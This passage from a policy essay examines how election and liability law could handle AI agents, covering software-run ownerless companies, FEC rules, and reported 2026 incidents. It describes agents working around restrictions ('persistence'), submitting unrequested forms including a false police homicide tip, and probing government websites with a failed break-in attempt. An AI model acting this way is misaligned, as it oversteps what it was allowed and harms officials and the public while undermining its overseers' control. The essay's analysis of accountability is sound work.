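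The FEC issues advisory opinions to people who want to know how the law applies to something they plan to do, and an opinion could settle some of this. Approving one takes four commissioners, and the FEC had fewer than four from May 2025 to the end of that year. The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority*, an interpretive rule from September 2024, covers the use of AI by people who falsely claim to act for a candidate or party. It describes the ban on such claims as "technology neutral", so AI-made media and forged signatures are treated the same way. The rule is not binding and doesn't deal with contributions. Applying the same approach to contributions would have the FEC look for the person using the software, which works well when there is such a person but not when there isn't.

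### A company with nobody in it

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could in effect have its own company. A person forms an LLC with herself as the only member. She writes an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, requiring it to do whatever a program decides. She puts in some money and resigns. If Bayern is right, the company survives her departure and can own property and make contracts under the program's control.

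Many state laws dissolve an LLC after 90 days without members. Bayern thinks the operating agreement can override this rule under the model statute that several states use. In a variant, two LLCs own each other, so each has a member that isn't human.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the argument in 2018 and found it alarming. LoPucki expected such entities to do best in crime, because there would be no human to arrest. American states also know little about who controls the companies they charter, and they compete to charter them, so a company that one state bans can move to another.

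LoPucki's point about ignorance still holds. A 2021 law required most American companies to report their human owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Super PAC money is hard to trace even when people run the super PACs. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), an ethics group alleges that two super PACs backed by AI investors each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. The corporations registered on the same day and give mail centres as their addresses. This is only an allegation, and it concerns where the money went, not who gave it.

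Critics, including the lawyer Matthew Scherer, reply that Bayern misreads the statutes. The 90-day rule most plausibly exists to give heirs time to bring in a new member after a sole owner dies. A judge would have to ignore that purpose to conclude that legislators had allowed ownerless companies run by software. This seems right, though a court could still rule otherwise.

An agent that tried to spend on elections by itself would also face practical obstacles. The Internal Revenue Service requires a company that wants a tax number to name a responsible human, and a bank must identify somebody with significant control over a company before opening its account. These rules make the strongest claims look hasty. *Non-human Citizens United?* (2026), a blog post by banapana, argues that an agent could incorporate itself in an afternoon, get a tax number and a bank account, and then spend unlimited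 amounts on elections without any human deciding to. It could do so only with a false name or one lent by a human.

The post gives a more modest example. In April 2026 a start-up called Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent named Luna a corporate card, a $100,000 budget and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and hired two people. But Andon Labs signed the lease and is the legal employer, so if Luna had sent $500 to a candidate, the start-up would have had to explain an illegal corporate contribution.

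If a company with no members did survive, the FEC's rules would bar it from giving to a candidate as a partnership, because it would have no partners to divide the gift among. If it filed as a corporation, it still couldn't give to candidates, but nothing in the super PAC rules would obviously stop it from giving a super PAC any amount.

The FEC's rules for trusts already offer a better model. A living trust may give to a candidate only if the person who benefits from it controls the money, and the campaign reports the gift as that person's. A dead person's estate can also give, through a trust set up by will, but only within the limits that applied in life. The beekeeper in Vermont could therefore have left a lawful sum to a campaign. If every company giving to a super PAC had to name a living person who approved the gift, the ownerless company could not give, and the others would face very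 little extra burden.

### Forms, searches and a false tip

The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved messages, not money. In most of them, people had given an agent a task, and the agent did something on a government website that nobody had asked for.

The false homicide tip in Philadelphia came from a gap in the model's instructions. Anthropic had asked the model to make up its own tasks on the web pages it reached. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The list didn't mention submitting forms. An anonymous comment on a federal rule involves none of the forbidden actions, so the same instructions would have allowed the model to submit one opposing the Labor Department's fee proposal.

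In a separate incident, the model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. This explains some of the other cases, such as getting past a fee, better than it explains the Philadelphia case, where nothing was blocking the model.

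NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had used public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. OpenAI found no access to accounts or non-public data. It said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, and that it was notifying organisations as its review continued.

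In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), working with the AI evaluation lab Transluce, report that agents made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department website in June, including a crude, failed attempt to break in. The agents seem to have been trying to answer a test question about school counsellors. Other agents probed sites belonging to the White House, the Justice Department and several states. The researchers found no case of an agent reaching information that wasn't already public, and the Education Department reported no effect on its systems.

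It isn't always clear whose agents these were. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", which is decent evidence that they came from OpenAI. Agents made a similar failed attempt on Canada's national archives, apparently seeking divorce records from 1905 to 1911, but Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute it to anyone. OpenAI said it was reviewing the lab's findings.

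Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of its cases as minimal and ranks them well below the cybersecurity incidents the company had reported earlier in the year. The company notified each agency, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. But the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

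The federal response put responsibility on the companies. The leaders of President Trump's AI task force said that notifying the government and repairing harm is "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Their statement applied to every AI company but set out no penalty. At its first official meeting a week later, the task force commissioned a report on subjects including "model control and accountability" but discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

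The task force called the use of government systems "fraudulent". Fraud normally requires intent to deceive, and nothing published suggests that any employee had it. Laws against false police reports have the same gap, since they punish people who know their report is false, and in Philadelphia no person knew there was a report.

### Who should answer

Under strict attribution, whoever deployed an agent is responsible for everything it does. Legislators could instead require agents to register before they contact officials or move money, or give agents a legal status of their own. The table shows how each option would apply to three acts.

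| | False tip to the police | Unasked gift of $3,500 | Super PAC gift from a company with no members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict attribution | The developer that ran the test pays for any harm | The user counts as the donor | Falls on the founder, if anyone can find her |
| Registration | Police know whom to call the same day | The campaign sees that software sent it and can ask the user | The company must name a human first |
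| Separate status | The agent pays from a fund that its owner filled | The agent is a donor with its own limit | Little change, because the company is already a legal person |

Strict attribution resembles how the law already treats software in business. Nearly every American state has adopted a model statute under which electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no human reviewed their actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

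These rules work for fares and contracts because it hardly matters what the airline or the buyer thought, but in politics it does matter. If the law attributes the gift to the machinist, who never asked for it, it counts him as a Ruiz supporter because of a guess his software made. The better rule would separate liability for an act from the opinion the act expresses. A farmer whose cow eats a neighbour's cabbages has to pay for them, but nobody concludes that he wanted the cow to eat them. Likewise, Anthropic should answer for the false tip without anyone treating the tip as Anthropic's evidence, and an agency should be able to strike out a comment that its supposed author never asked for.

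When the user and the developer are different parties, somebody still has to bear the cost. A user can fairly be held responsible for the results a sensible person would expect from her instruction. For anything else, the developer is the better choice, because it can retrain the model and buy insurance, whereas the cleaner could face a penalty she can't afford for an act she couldn't foresee. Developers would probably protect themselves by stopping their agents from doing anything political. The cleaner would then lose her help with comments, while the trucking company could pay for software without the restriction.

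Registration would mainly help officials find out who is behind an agent. American owners of drones heavier than 250 grams already have to register them and mark them with a number, and an agent could include a similar number when it submits a form. The police could then have traced the tip in July. A sealed register that officials could open only with a court's permission would let people like the cleaner stay anonymous. But an agent that goes past a stopping point might also drop its number, and anyone running a freely available model on their own computer could choose not to register. Registration also doesn't settle what the identified person owes, so it needs a liability rule alongside it.

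A separate legal status might help make agents pay for harm, but treating them as separate political donors would be a mistake. If each agent had its own $3,500 limit, someone with 100 agents could give a candidate $350,000 per election through them. The FEC already makes political committees under common control share one contribution limit. The same rule for agents would count their contributions against their owner's limit, even if they had their own legal status.
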